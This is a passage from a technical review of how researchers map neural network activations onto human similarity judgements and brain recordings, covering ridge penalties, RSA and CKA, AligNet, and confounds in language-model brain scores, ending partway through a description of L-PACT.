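A linear map still cannot produce some properties. Suppose the example also includes a brick, neither green nor animate, at (0, 0). In Model 1, the coordinates of the leaf and the dog add up to (1, 0.5), as do those of the brick and the lizard. Any linear map must preserve that equality, so it cannot produce the property "either green or animate, but not both", which would be 1 for the leaf and the dog and 0 for the brick and the lizard. A good linear fit means that the model has already done any nonlinear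 computation needed for the human dimension. Neuroscientists care about this partly because a linear map roughly approximates what a later brain area could read out.

#### Why an unpenalised map can fit anything

This evidence disappears when the model has too many features for the number of items. Take the leaf, the lizard and the dog again, and let the map add a constant, which acts as a third feature. The target is the number of letters in each object's English name, which has nothing to do with either model. The formula

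letters = 3 × green + 4 × animate + 1

gives 4 for the leaf, 6 for the lizard and 3 for the dog, all of which are correct. It gives 1 for the brick, which has five letters.

A target for n items is a list of n numbers. If the model has n independent features across those items, a linear map can combine them to produce any such list, so it can always fit those items with no error. Kornblith and colleagues prove the related result that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear transformations of a representation gives the same value to every representation with as many independent features as items. A layer with 2,048 units could have enough independent features for this to happen with all 1,854 THINGS objects.

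That result concerns scores calculated on the same items used to fit the map, and testing on new items largely removes the problem. But new triplets of the same objects aren't enough, because a map that can place each fitted object anywhere can also do well on unseen combinations of those objects. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* therefore used separate sets of images for fitting and testing.

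#### What the ridge penalty does

The usual protection during fitting is the ridge penalty, which adds λ‖B‖² to the squared error. The best weights then have a direct formula:

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Ridge regression shrinks the contribution of each principal component of the activations, and it shrinks the components with the least variance most. If the squared values along a component add up to s, ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies that component's contribution by s / (s + λ). With λ = 10, a component with s = 90 keeps 90% of its contribution, and one with s = 1 keeps about 9%.

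Ridge regression therefore favours information that accounts for a lot of the model's activity. Rotating the activations beforehand doesn't change the predictions, but reweighting them does. For example, recovering Model 1's animacy feature takes a weight of 1 from Model 1's activations and 0.5 from Model 2's, so the penalty is four times as high for Model 1. Only the penalty gives the researcher some chance of telling the two models apart. Researchers usually choose the λ whose map best predicts held-out data, and with plenty of data that λ may be too small for the penalty to matter.

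For odd-one-out choices, a plain ridge penalty has an awkward default, since it pulls every weight towards zero and can make a model's predictions worse than they were without a map. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* instead penalised the distance between the map W and the nearest multiple of the identity matrix,

min over γ of ‖W − γI‖²,

so that a heavy penalty returns the original model, apart from its overall scale. Suppose that people's choices match Model 2. Model 1 then needs weights of 0.5 and 2, for which the penalty is 1.125 (before multiplying by λ), whereas Model 2 needs no change and its penalty is zero.

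The weights are hard to interpret. If two units always respond identically, ridge regression splits the weight equally between them, so each gets less than it would have alone. A small weight therefore doesn't prove that a unit lacks the relevant information.

#### Whether linear differences should count

Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring all linear differences, because a network's next layer can cancel them. If one layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues replied that the two versions train differently, since gradient descent learns first from the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different starting points developed similar large principal components, so the relative size of features isn't arbitrary.

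Their reply seems stronger for comparisons with human similarity judgements. Models 1 and 2 differ only in the relative size of greenness and animacy, which determines which object is the odd one out. Researchers can reasonably let the map adjust that relative size as an attention weight, but they can't then treat the resulting agreement as a property of the original model.

### Nonlinear maps

A flexible enough nonlinear map can compute the human dimension itself. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an early or a late layer of a vision network better predicts activity in the inferotemporal cortex. A powerful map could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference the researcher wanted to measure. Given enough data, it could even start from the pixels.

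Ivanova and colleagues argue that flexible maps are fine for finding out whether brain activity contains information about a feature, or for building a simulator that predicts responses as accurately as possible. Flexible maps cause problems in comparisons between models. They also cause problems in causal tests, because an unrestricted nonlinear map can make almost any network appear to implement a given process.

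Nonlinear maps can also be quite restrictive. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression from one copy to another was only moderately accurate for the units' outputs, but much better for the values just before each layer's nonlinear activation function. They therefore designed a map that undoes the activation function, applies a linear map and reapplies the function. This map predicted the outputs substantially better than linear regression.

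For comparison, they tried a seven-layer neural network as the map. It was hardly more accurate than the three-step map, and it made the networks' layers harder to tell apart. This supports Ivanova and colleagues' view that researchers should judge a map by its complexity rather than by whether it is linear.

### Comparing without a fitted map

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids these choices by comparing tables of distances, usually with a rank correlation. In Model 1, the leaf is 0.5 from the lizard, and the lizard is 1 from the dog. In Model 2, those two distances are swapped. The leaf is 1.12 from the dog in both models. The rank correlation between the two tables is 0.5, though a real study would need far more than three distances. RSA therefore detects the reweighting that a diagonal map would remove.

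Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works in a similar way, but with inner products. In its linear form, once every column of X and Y has an average of zero, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator of CKA sums the squared inner products between every feature of one system and every feature of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals the agreement between the two tables of item-by-item similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The denominator removes differences in overall scale. CKA is 1 between Model 1 and any rotated copy of it, but about 0.64 between Models 1 and 2.

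Both CKA and RSA involve assumptions about which differences matter. CKA ignores rotations, and so does RSA with straight-line distances. But researchers also commonly measure dissimilarity by correlating two items' activation patterns, and then a rotation can change the RSA score. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that RSA could be seen as an implicit map into a shared space, where each item's coordinates are its distances from the other items.

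The main benefit of RSA and CKA is that they fit nothing to the human data, so fitting cannot raise the score. But a model with the right features and the wrong weights gets a low score. If the weights that match the human data only reflect what people attended to in one experiment, RSA and CKA will underestimate the model.

### The direction of the map

Most studies use the model to predict the human data, and success in that direction doesn't imply success in the other. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent units with equal variance, 49 of which match the human latents exactly. A linear map from the model predicts the latents perfectly, but the reverse map can predict only those 49 units, or 4.9% of the model's variance.

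The two directions also treat the size of features differently. If the 49 matching units varied ten times as widely as the others, the forward score would still be perfect, while the reverse score would rise to about 84%. Without a penalty, the forward map only tests whether the information is there. The reverse map also shows how much of the model's activity it accounts for. (It doesn't help with Models 1 and 2, since both have the same two features and each map would be perfect in both directions.)

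This may explain some disappointing results with linear maps. Khosla and Williams compared two convolutional networks and two transformers with fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. Linear prediction from model to brain gave all four networks similar scores, but soft matching gave the convolutional networks higher scores in the ventral visual stream, the pathway most associated with recognising objects. They concluded that linear maps might be too permissive. Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison using ridge regression in both directions and found that this separated the models more than soft matching did.

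The researchers found the same pattern with topographic networks, whose training encourages nearby units to respond alike, as nearby neurons do in the visual cortex. Ridge regression from model to brain barely distinguished these networks from ordinary ones, but regression from brain to model distinguished them strongly and gave higher scores to networks with a moderate version of this constraint. In mouse recordings, stricter maps separated the models more from model to brain and less from brain to model. When the researchers averaged the two directions, the methods separated the models roughly equally. Mapping in only one direction may therefore have been as much of a problem as using a linear map. However, a larger gap between models isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

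The reverse direction, predicting a model's units from neural responses, can also show which parts of the model have no counterpart in the brain. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) labelled the 20% of units that neural responses predicted best "common" and the 20% they predicted worst "unique", then repeated the comparison with each group separately.

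A low reverse score is ambiguous, however, because the human data may be incomplete. Recordings capture only some of the brain's neurons, a problem that Thobani and colleagues list as unresolved. The limitation is more severe for latents inferred from judgements, since a linear map from 49 latents can reproduce at most 49 independent directions in a model. For example, a model would score lower for telling breeds of terrier apart, which people can also do but random triplets rarely test.

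## Maps fitted to human similarity judgements

To predict how similar people will find two images, researchers usually apply a linear map W to the network's activations for each image and take the inner product of the results. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations, the predicted similarity is

sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M = WᵀW.

The main studies since 2018 differ in which matrices M they allow and in what they do to prevent overfitting.

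### Reweighting features to match ratings

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, used a diagonal M, which gives each feature one weight. They assembled six sets of 120 photographs, five of which each covered a single category, such as animals or furniture. More than 1,200 online workers rated the similarity of pairs within a set from 0 to 10, and each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings.

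The network that fitted best was VGG, an image classifier with 4,096 units in its last hidden layer. Its predicted similarity for photographs i and j was

sᵢⱼ = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for photograph i. Finding the weights wₖ is an ordinary ridge regression in which each pair of photographs is one data point. The table gives the share of variation in the ratings that VGG explained, along with the reliability of the ratings.

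| Photographs | No map | Map, new images | Map, new pairs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

When the regression was tested on new pairs, its scores came close to the reliability of the ratings, but both photographs had usually appeared in other pairs used for fitting. Two scores were slightly above the reliability figure, so that figure can't be a strict ceiling. The gain was much smaller for photographs not used in the fitting. For automobiles, it fell from 28 percentage points to 7.

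The weights didn't transfer between sets either. Peterson and colleagues applied the weights from each set to the other five, and in all 30 cases the predictions were worse than with no map. Weights fitted to all six sets together doubled the variation explained, from 30% to 60%. They also report good results for sets left out of the fitting, but these are hard to reconcile with their other results. Weights fitted to the other five sets explained 63% of the variation for fruits, although weights fitted to fruits explained only 36% for new photographs of fruit.

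A separate experiment gives better evidence that the map captured something about people. The researchers sorted new photographs into groups, using either the original or the reweighted similarities, and asked participants to learn the groups by trial and error. Participants were more accurate at learning the groups based on the reweighted similarities. When the researchers reweighted older, hand-designed image features in the same way, the groups became harder to learn, so the benefit depended on the network's features.

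### Which axes to reweight

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) questioned whether reweighting individual units makes sense, because the classifier's last layer could undo any rotation of them. Khosla and Williams's later experiments suggest that the axes are less arbitrary than this argument implies. A full matrix M would avoid the problem, but with 4,096 units it has about 16.8 million entries, and Peterson and colleagues had only 7,140 average ratings per set.

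They also objected that Peterson and colleagues had subtracted each unit's average from the activations, which changes the angles between images. For example, the cosine of the angle between the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 0.6, so the two images count as fairly similar. Subtracting the average, (2, 2), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions. The original angles are meaningful because the classifier uses them to decide what an image shows.

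To address this, they left the activations uncentred and described them by their top k principal components, calculated from 23,400 other photographs of birds. The components provide less arbitrary axes, and the choice of k sets the number of weights. However, people may not attend to these components. With a full matrix, the choice of axes hardly matters except to determine which information the researcher discards.

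The human data were 112,784 comparisons in which people had decided which of two bird photographs was more like a third, the query. If the similarities of the two candidates to the query are s₁ and s₂, the model's probability of choosing the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

The original activations predicted 67.8% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Peterson and colleagues' method predicted 78.0%, and the best full matrix predicted 90.3%.

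That matrix was asymmetric, so the similarity of A to B could differ from the similarity of B to A. Psychologists have long reported such asymmetries. For example, people might judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. An asymmetric M cannot be written as WᵀW, and in effect it applies one map to the query and another to the candidates. It also has about twice as many free parameters as a symmetric matrix, so some of the improvement may come from the added flexibility.

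The 90.3% accuracy is for new comparisons of photographs that were also used to fit the map. There were only 208 photographs, and each appeared in about 1,600 comparisons on average. The map reached its best accuracy with 2,048 components, far more than the number of photographs, so it could have placed each photograph almost anywhere. When Attarian and colleagues tested on photographs left out of the fitting, accuracy fell, although the full matrices still did better than the diagonal one.

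### Fitting odd-one-out choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, held out objects from the start. They fitted a full linear map to the 1.46 million odd-one-out choices in the first THINGS release by minimising

−(1/n) Σ log p(choice | W) + λ‖W‖²,

where n is the number of choices and p is the softmax probability from the choice model, calculated from the mapped activations. Researchers call this linear probing, whereas a zero-shot comparison uses the network's own similarities without a map.

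They put two-thirds of the objects in a fitting group and one-third in a test group, and discarded every triplet that contained objects from both. A triplet falls entirely in the fitting group with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and entirely in the test group with probability 1/27, so this split discards two-thirds of the triplets. About 433,000 triplets remained for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

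In the zero-shot comparison, a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with people (r = 0.10). Agreement differed substantially between training objectives for the same architecture but little between architectures for the same objective, and having more parameters didn't improve it.

The map raised most scores and narrowed the differences between training objectives. The best networks, which had learned from image–caption pairs or from the very large image collection JFT-3B, reached 60–61.5%. VICE reached about 64%, but its test was easier because it can only predict choices about objects it was fitted to. The map also improved agreement with two other datasets, in which people had arranged images on a screen by similarity, which is good evidence that the map hadn't merely been fitted to the peculiarities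 of one task.

The image–caption networks scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap. The more recent *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026), however, summarises the literature as showing that larger architectures and more diverse training data both typically bring networks closer to people.

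### What the penalty preserves

The penalty λ‖W‖² pulls every weight towards zero, which can destroy information that the human choices don't test. For example, shrinking a direction that separates two breeds of dog lowers the penalty and barely worsens the fit to human choices on random triplets.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) measured the damage the map does to the representations of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Only 12.2% of 50,000 photographs had the same most similar photograph before and after the map was applied.

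With a penalty on the distance from a scaled identity matrix, ‖W − γI‖², the figure was 73.7%. This is the penalty that *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* later used. The best γ is the average of W's diagonal entries. Adding a further term to the loss raised the figure to 76.3%. For each photograph i, the term turns the similarities to all other photographs into probabilities, Pᵢⱼ before the map and Qᵢⱼ after it, and adds

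−Σ Pᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ.

Close neighbours have the highest probabilities, so this term mainly discourages the map from separating them. Distant photographs can still move.

The table shows the effect on one large CLIP network. In few-shot classification, the network has to learn each category from five examples, and in anomaly detection, it has to spot images that don't belong to a given category.

| | No map | Penalty towards zero | Identity penalty and neighbour term |
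|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Few-shot classification | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The two maps predict human choices almost equally well, but one of them makes few-shot classification 20 points worse. A high score on THINGS therefore doesn't show that a mapped network makes the fine distinctions people make.

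Fitting also changed the networks' ranking. Of three CLIP networks, the one that agreed best with people before fitting, at 52.78%, agreed least afterwards, though all three were then within 0.6 points of one another.

The researchers also fitted maps to deliberately wrong answers. These maps either left performance unchanged or made it much worse, so the gains depended on the content of the human judgements. But networks trained only on ImageNet gained little on most of the classification and anomaly tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case no reweighting could recover them.

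### Predicting the human dimensions first

Another approach predicts the human latents and then calculates similarity from them. Researchers fitted ridge regressions from the activations of each of 53 networks to the 49 SPoSE dimensions, using the 1,854 THINGS photographs. To compare two new images, they predicted 49 values for each and calculated how likely people would be to pick a third image as the odd one out, averaged over many possible third images.

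The resulting similarities correlated at up to 0.89 with those from the original embedding, or 0.93 when the researchers combined eight networks. New human judgements are a better test, because the reference similarities came from the same 49 dimensions that the regressions had learned to predict. The combination of eight networks reached a correlation of 0.90 for 48 images of objects that aren't in THINGS, and up to 0.84 for three older sets of varied images, whose similarity data came from other tasks. On varied images, this approach usually predicted people's judgements better than reweighting the activations directly.

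It did badly on narrow categories. On Peterson and colleagues' five single-category sets, the highest correlation was 0.541, or about 29% of the variation explained. Weights fitted within each category had explained 35% to 74% of the variation for new photographs. The likely reason is again that random triplets rarely test fine distinctions.

The researchers also asked people to rate the 48 images on each of the 49 dimensions. Similarities calculated from these ratings had correlations of 0.80 and 0.84 with people's judgements on two sets of images, compared with 0.81 and 0.85 for one of the best networks. The network therefore doesn't seem to be worse than people at estimating the dimensions from an image.

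The intermediate step lets a researcher see which dimension a network gets wrong, but the map can never be richer than the embedding it predicts. Attarian and colleagues raised this objection to work by Sanders and Nosofsky, who had mapped activations to coordinates from multidimensional scaling. The map's axes also come partly from the embedding's prior. For ranking networks, though, the choice between the two approaches may hardly matter. When Muttenthaler and colleagues predicted VICE dimensions by regression and used them to calculate odd-one-out accuracies, the results correlated at 0.98 with the accuracies from the directly fitted map.

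### AligNet

The THINGS odd-one-out task has millions of judgements, but they cover only 1,854 photographs, which is very few for retraining a large network. AligNet, the method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025), uses a fitted map to generate judgements about more images.

The researchers first built a teacher by fitting an affine map, Wx + b (a linear map plus a constant), to the activations of SigLIP, another network trained on images and captions. They used the identity penalty but replaced people's individual answers with the three probabilities that VICE gives for each triplet. For one triplet, the loss is

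Σ p log(p / q),

where p is VICE's probability for each possible answer and q is the teacher's. Suppose that VICE gives the three answers 50%, 40% and 10%. A single recorded answer would push the teacher towards 100% for one of them, whereas this loss is lowest when the teacher also gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The study calls this uncertainty distillation.

The teacher predicted 61.7% of the test choices on THINGS, against the study's ceiling of 66.67%. The best networks had already reached 60–61.5% with individual answers, so the teacher's accuracy was not the main advance.

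Next, the researchers ran the ImageNet training photographs through the teacher and clustered the results into groups resembling broad categories. They drew triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities as pseudo-labels. No person judged these triplets, so any systematic error in the teacher carried over into the new data.

Finally, they fine-tuned other vision networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. A penalty on changes to each student's parameters helped preserve what the student had already learned.

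To test the student models, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people chose the odd one out in three types of triplet. Coarse triplets combined broadly different categories, fine triplets stayed within one category, and class-boundary triplets tested whether people and networks put the boundary between categories in the same place.

| Triplets | Students before | Students after | Human-to-human reliability |
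|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Class boundary | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

The largest improvement was on coarse triplets, where every student scored above the human figure. The two percentages are measured differently, though. The human figure follows the leave-one-out rule, which compares each person's answer with the majority of the others, while the students' score compares their answer with the majority of everyone. The result therefore doesn't show that the students predict people's judgements better than people do.

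For example, suppose five people judge two triplets and split 4–1 on the first and 3–2 on the second. With ties counting as half a match, the leave-one-out rule gives 80% for the first and 30% for the second, so human reliability averages 55%. A model that picks the majority answer both times scores 100%.

The highest possible score on Levels is therefore 100%, so 61.92% is not a noise ceiling. On THINGS, the highest possible score is below 100% because the test choices are individual people's answers, which no model can predict perfectly.

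Other results make it unlikely that the students only became better at one scoring rule. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between their uncertainty about coarse triplets and how long people took to answer from less than 0.2 to about 0.5. When an AligNet student and a comparison network without the alignment chose differently, every participant agreed more often with the student. One-shot classification, which provides a single example of each category, improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On fine triplets, however, the network that had agreed best with people before fine-tuning did not improve.

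### Improving the match without human judgements

A linear map that makes a network more human-like can also be learned without fitting it to human data. Demircan and colleagues learned one from thousands of artificial tasks. They took concepts such as "fabric items" from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into a large number of more interpretable features. A second network received a short sequence of images and had to infer from feedback which concept currently mattered. Its first step was a linear projection of the activations, and the researchers kept only that projection for the comparison with people.

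The projection improved predictions of THINGS choices for all four networks that Demircan and colleagues tested, and of Levels choices in all but one comparison. They fitted only a temperature for each participant to the choices, so a flexible map cannot have produced the agreement. A version trained on the same tasks without having to work out the concept from the sequence usually did worse. They infer that people's representations may be organised as they are because people constantly have to learn new distinctions from a few examples. People still influenced the map indirectly, because the concepts came from CLIP, which had learned from captions.

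### Maps that depend on context

All the maps so far give two images the same similarity regardless of which other images are present. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog is a reasonable odd one out, since the others are vehicles. But when people also saw a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe, because the dog and cart images both contain animals.

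Their model first applies an affine map to each image and normalises the result to length 1, giving x̃. It then calculates similarity as

sᵢⱼ = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ,

where the matrix A_c depends on the context image c. A single linear layer converts the activations for c into a smaller matrix B_c, with 16 or 32 rows, and A_c is B_cᵀB_c. Each context thus selects a few directions in the activation space and ignores the others. Two identity penalties keep the affine map and A_c close to the original similarities.

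This resembles Nosofsky's attention weights, but Born and colleagues point out that the model can stretch any direction in the activation space, whereas people can attend only to certain dimensions. The table shows the model's accuracy on new trials for three networks before and after AligNet fine-tuning, with a fixed affine map for comparison.

| Network | No map | Fixed map | Context-dependent map |
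|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context adds 7 to 10 points in every row. A fixed map adds less than 3 points to the networks already fine-tuned with AligNet, which suggests that fixed similarities are close to their limit on this task.

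The gain from context is probably overstated, because the researchers inferred odd-one-out judgements from a different task. Participants saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Each answer gave six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one rejected image, which the researchers treated as the odd one out. But the two chosen images may both resemble the query without resembling each other, as when someone shown a horse-drawn cart picks a horse and a car.

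The query then served as the context image, so the context-dependent model received the image that people had compared the others with, and the fixed map did not. A model could do well on these triplets by finding the image least like the query, without learning how context changes the similarity between the other two. The researchers also split the data by trial, so the same images could appear in both fitting and testing. A stricter test would hold out images and include a baseline that rejects the image least like the query.

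## Maps between model activations and brain recordings, and their confounds

An encoding model is a representation map that predicts brain recordings from model activations. For language, researchers give a person and a language model the same text and test whether the model's activations predict activity in each part of the person's brain. This works much as it does for photographs, except that words arrive in a fixed order and brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later. Much of the dispute over these maps comes from these two differences.

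### An encoding model step by step

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers. Each person listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language, in nine runs of about ten minutes, while the scanner recorded the whole brain every two seconds.

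The researchers first ran the text through multilingual BERT one sentence at a time. Each of its 12 layers produced 768 numbers for every word.

Next, they had to allow for the slow blood response. If x_w is the list of activations for word w, t_w the time at which the word begins and h the typical rise and fall of the blood response, the features at time t are

z(t) = Σ h(t − t_w) x_w,

summed over all the words so far. A word therefore contributes most to the features a few seconds after the listener hears it. As a check, the researchers also tried a version that assumes no particular shape for h and instead gives the regression separate copies of the features at delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The map of well-predicted regions looked similar.

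They then fitted a ridge regression from z(t) to the signal in each of 416 brain regions. Many studies instead fit one regression per voxel, which preserves finer detail but leaves more noise in each signal. They used eight of the nine runs to choose the penalty and fit the regression. The brain score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity in the ninth run, averaged over all nine choices of test run.

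Many studies then divide the score by a noise ceiling, which can make a low correlation look much higher. When Yang and colleagues averaged their raw correlations over large groups of regions, the highest was 0.038. If the ceiling for those regions were 0.1, the normalised score would be 0.38. Normalisation also magnifies any error in the estimated ceiling, and it doesn't show which features of the text or the recording made the prediction possible.

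### Brain-Score and the early language results

In 2016, Huth and colleagues used natural speech to map how word meanings relate to activity across the cortex. The map was surprisingly symmetrical between the hemispheres, given that the left is dominant for language. In 2018, Jain and Huth used a language model to add the words' context to such maps. That same year, Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a benchmark that rated vision networks by how well they predicted neural responses. "Brain score" has since become a general name for such results.

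Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested how well 43 language models predict brain recordings. According to Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, it is the most cited study in this line of research and had three main results. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the recordings best and accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. Untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well.

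The 2021 study took the first two results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. It took the third as a sign that the transformer architecture, which nearly all large language models use, is itself somewhat brain-like.

### Neighbouring time points

Those results depended on how the researchers divided the data. One of their three datasets, Pereira, contains fMRI responses to short passages, which participants read one sentence at a time. The researchers assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so the neighbours of a test sentence were usually in the fitting set. Recordings made a few seconds apart are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If a voxel's signal happens to be high throughout a four-sentence passage, a map given only the passage number can learn this from three of the sentences and predict the high signal for the fourth.

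Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, turned this idea into a baseline that didn't depend on the words. They gave each sentence its own feature and then blurred the features within each passage, so sentences had similar features if they came from the same passage and no features in common otherwise.

With random splits, it predicted the Pereira recordings better than GPT2-XL did. To find out whether the two were predicting the same part of the signal, Feghhi and colleagues fitted them separately and together and calculated

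share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_model.

If the model alone explains 10% of the variance, the baseline alone 8%, and the two together 11%, the model adds 3 points to the baseline. The baseline therefore accounts for the other 7 of the model's 10 points, or 70% of what the model explains. In Pereira's two experiments, the baseline accounted for 81.5% and 62.7%.

The random split also inflated some layers' scores more than others, nearly reversing their ranking. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with random splits, but its middle layers scored highest when the researchers held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

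Hadidi and colleagues repeated the analysis on all three datasets from the 2021 study. They also held out whole passages, sentences or stories, then tested what simple features could explain.

| Dataset | Recordings | Share explained by the wordless baseline, random splits | Share explained by simple features, whole blocks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI, 10 people reading passages | over 80% | over 85% |
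| Fedorenko | Implanted electrodes, 5 people reading sentences | over 50% | over 80% |
| Blank | fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With whole blocks held out, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared among models that take context into account. It remained only when the comparison included static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs and do badly on both measures. Left-to-right transformers like GPT2-XL did not consistently beat other language models.

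Pereira contains several passages on each topic, so researchers can hold out whole passages and still have every topic in the fitting data. Hadidi and colleagues make this point in reply to the argument that random splits expose the map to a wider range of topics during fitting. They also acknowledge that the wordless baseline probably captures some real responses to language, because sentences in the same passage are about the same thing. The baseline's success therefore doesn't prove that GPT2-XL's score came entirely from slow drift, but it does show that a high score with random splits is almost no evidence about language.

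This error is not typical of the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that used random splits, seven of them on these three datasets. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had random splits.

### Sentence length, position and word rate

Holding out whole passages doesn't control for features that recur in every passage. Brain activity may change from the first sentence to the fourth, or increase with the number of words, and a map can learn either pattern from the training passages and use it to predict activity in the held-out ones.

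Feghhi and colleagues used sentence position and length to explain why untrained models do well. GPT2-XL adds a different list of numbers to each word according to its position in the text, and even random lists give sentences in the same position similar activations. The activations also reflect sentence length, because the network's activation function suppresses most negative values and so makes the average output positive. When researchers add up the activations of all the words in a sentence, longer sentences therefore get larger totals.

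In the Pereira dataset, sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. After correction for multiple comparisons, adding the untrained network to these two features didn't significantly improve predictions for any voxel. This removes most of the support these data had given to the idea that the architecture itself is brain-like.

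Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity for the trained model. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance each feature set accounts for when whole passages are held out.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| … plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| … plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
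| … plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only the first row is clearly a confound. Static word embeddings carry information about meaning, so the second row is compatible with people and models representing words in similar ways. It counts against the stronger claim that these scores reflect how GPT2-XL combines words in context. The last row is harder to interpret because the structure features are averages of GPT2-XL's own activations over sentences with the same grammar.

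In the Fedorenko data, where participants read eight-word sentences one word at a time, word position accounted for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explained in the recordings. But activity at many of the electrodes builds up over the sentence as the reader constructs its meaning. A position feature would predict that build-up whatever caused it, so removing everything that correlates with position could also remove part of the process researchers want to study.

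Word rate raises a similar problem for brain recordings made while people listen to speech. Suppose one unit in a model has the value 1 for every word. After the adjustment for the blood response, its feature z(t) is a weighted count of recent words. The unit doesn't distinguish one word from another, but it can still predict any region that responds more to faster speech. In the Blank data, position and word rate together predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

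### The number and choice of features

A layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 units, while Pereira's larger experiment has 384 sentences. Even with a regularization penalty and held-out data, a large set of features may predict brain recordings better than a small one merely because it has more patterns to combine. A useful control is random features with the same number of columns and smoothness over time.

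A regression that applies one penalty to all features can also underestimate how much sentence length explains, because a single column for sentence length may get too little weight beside 1,600 columns of activations. Feghhi and colleagues avoided this with banded ridge regression, which gives each group of features its own penalty.

With so few sentences, a regression may also make the opposite error and miss useful information in a large model, especially after the simple features have explained much of the signal. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that many newer studies collect far more data per participant.

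Researchers also have to choose how to turn the activations for several words into one list of numbers per scan. In the Pereira dataset, using only the last token of each sentence favoured left-to-right models, which significantly outperformed bidirectional models in 51.1% of comparisons. When Hadidi and colleagues instead averaged or summed the activations over each sentence, left-to-right models did so in fewer than 10% of comparisons.

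### L-PACT

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, a single-author preprint from May, combines many of these controls in a procedure called L-PACT. To count as aligned, a model has to pass four tests:

1. Its activations predict held-out recordings better than nuisance features and every control.
2. Its pattern of similarity to different parts of the brain resembles the pattern found between brain areas.
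3. Removing one kind of information, such as how surprising each word is, mainly harms the prediction of the matching brain signals.
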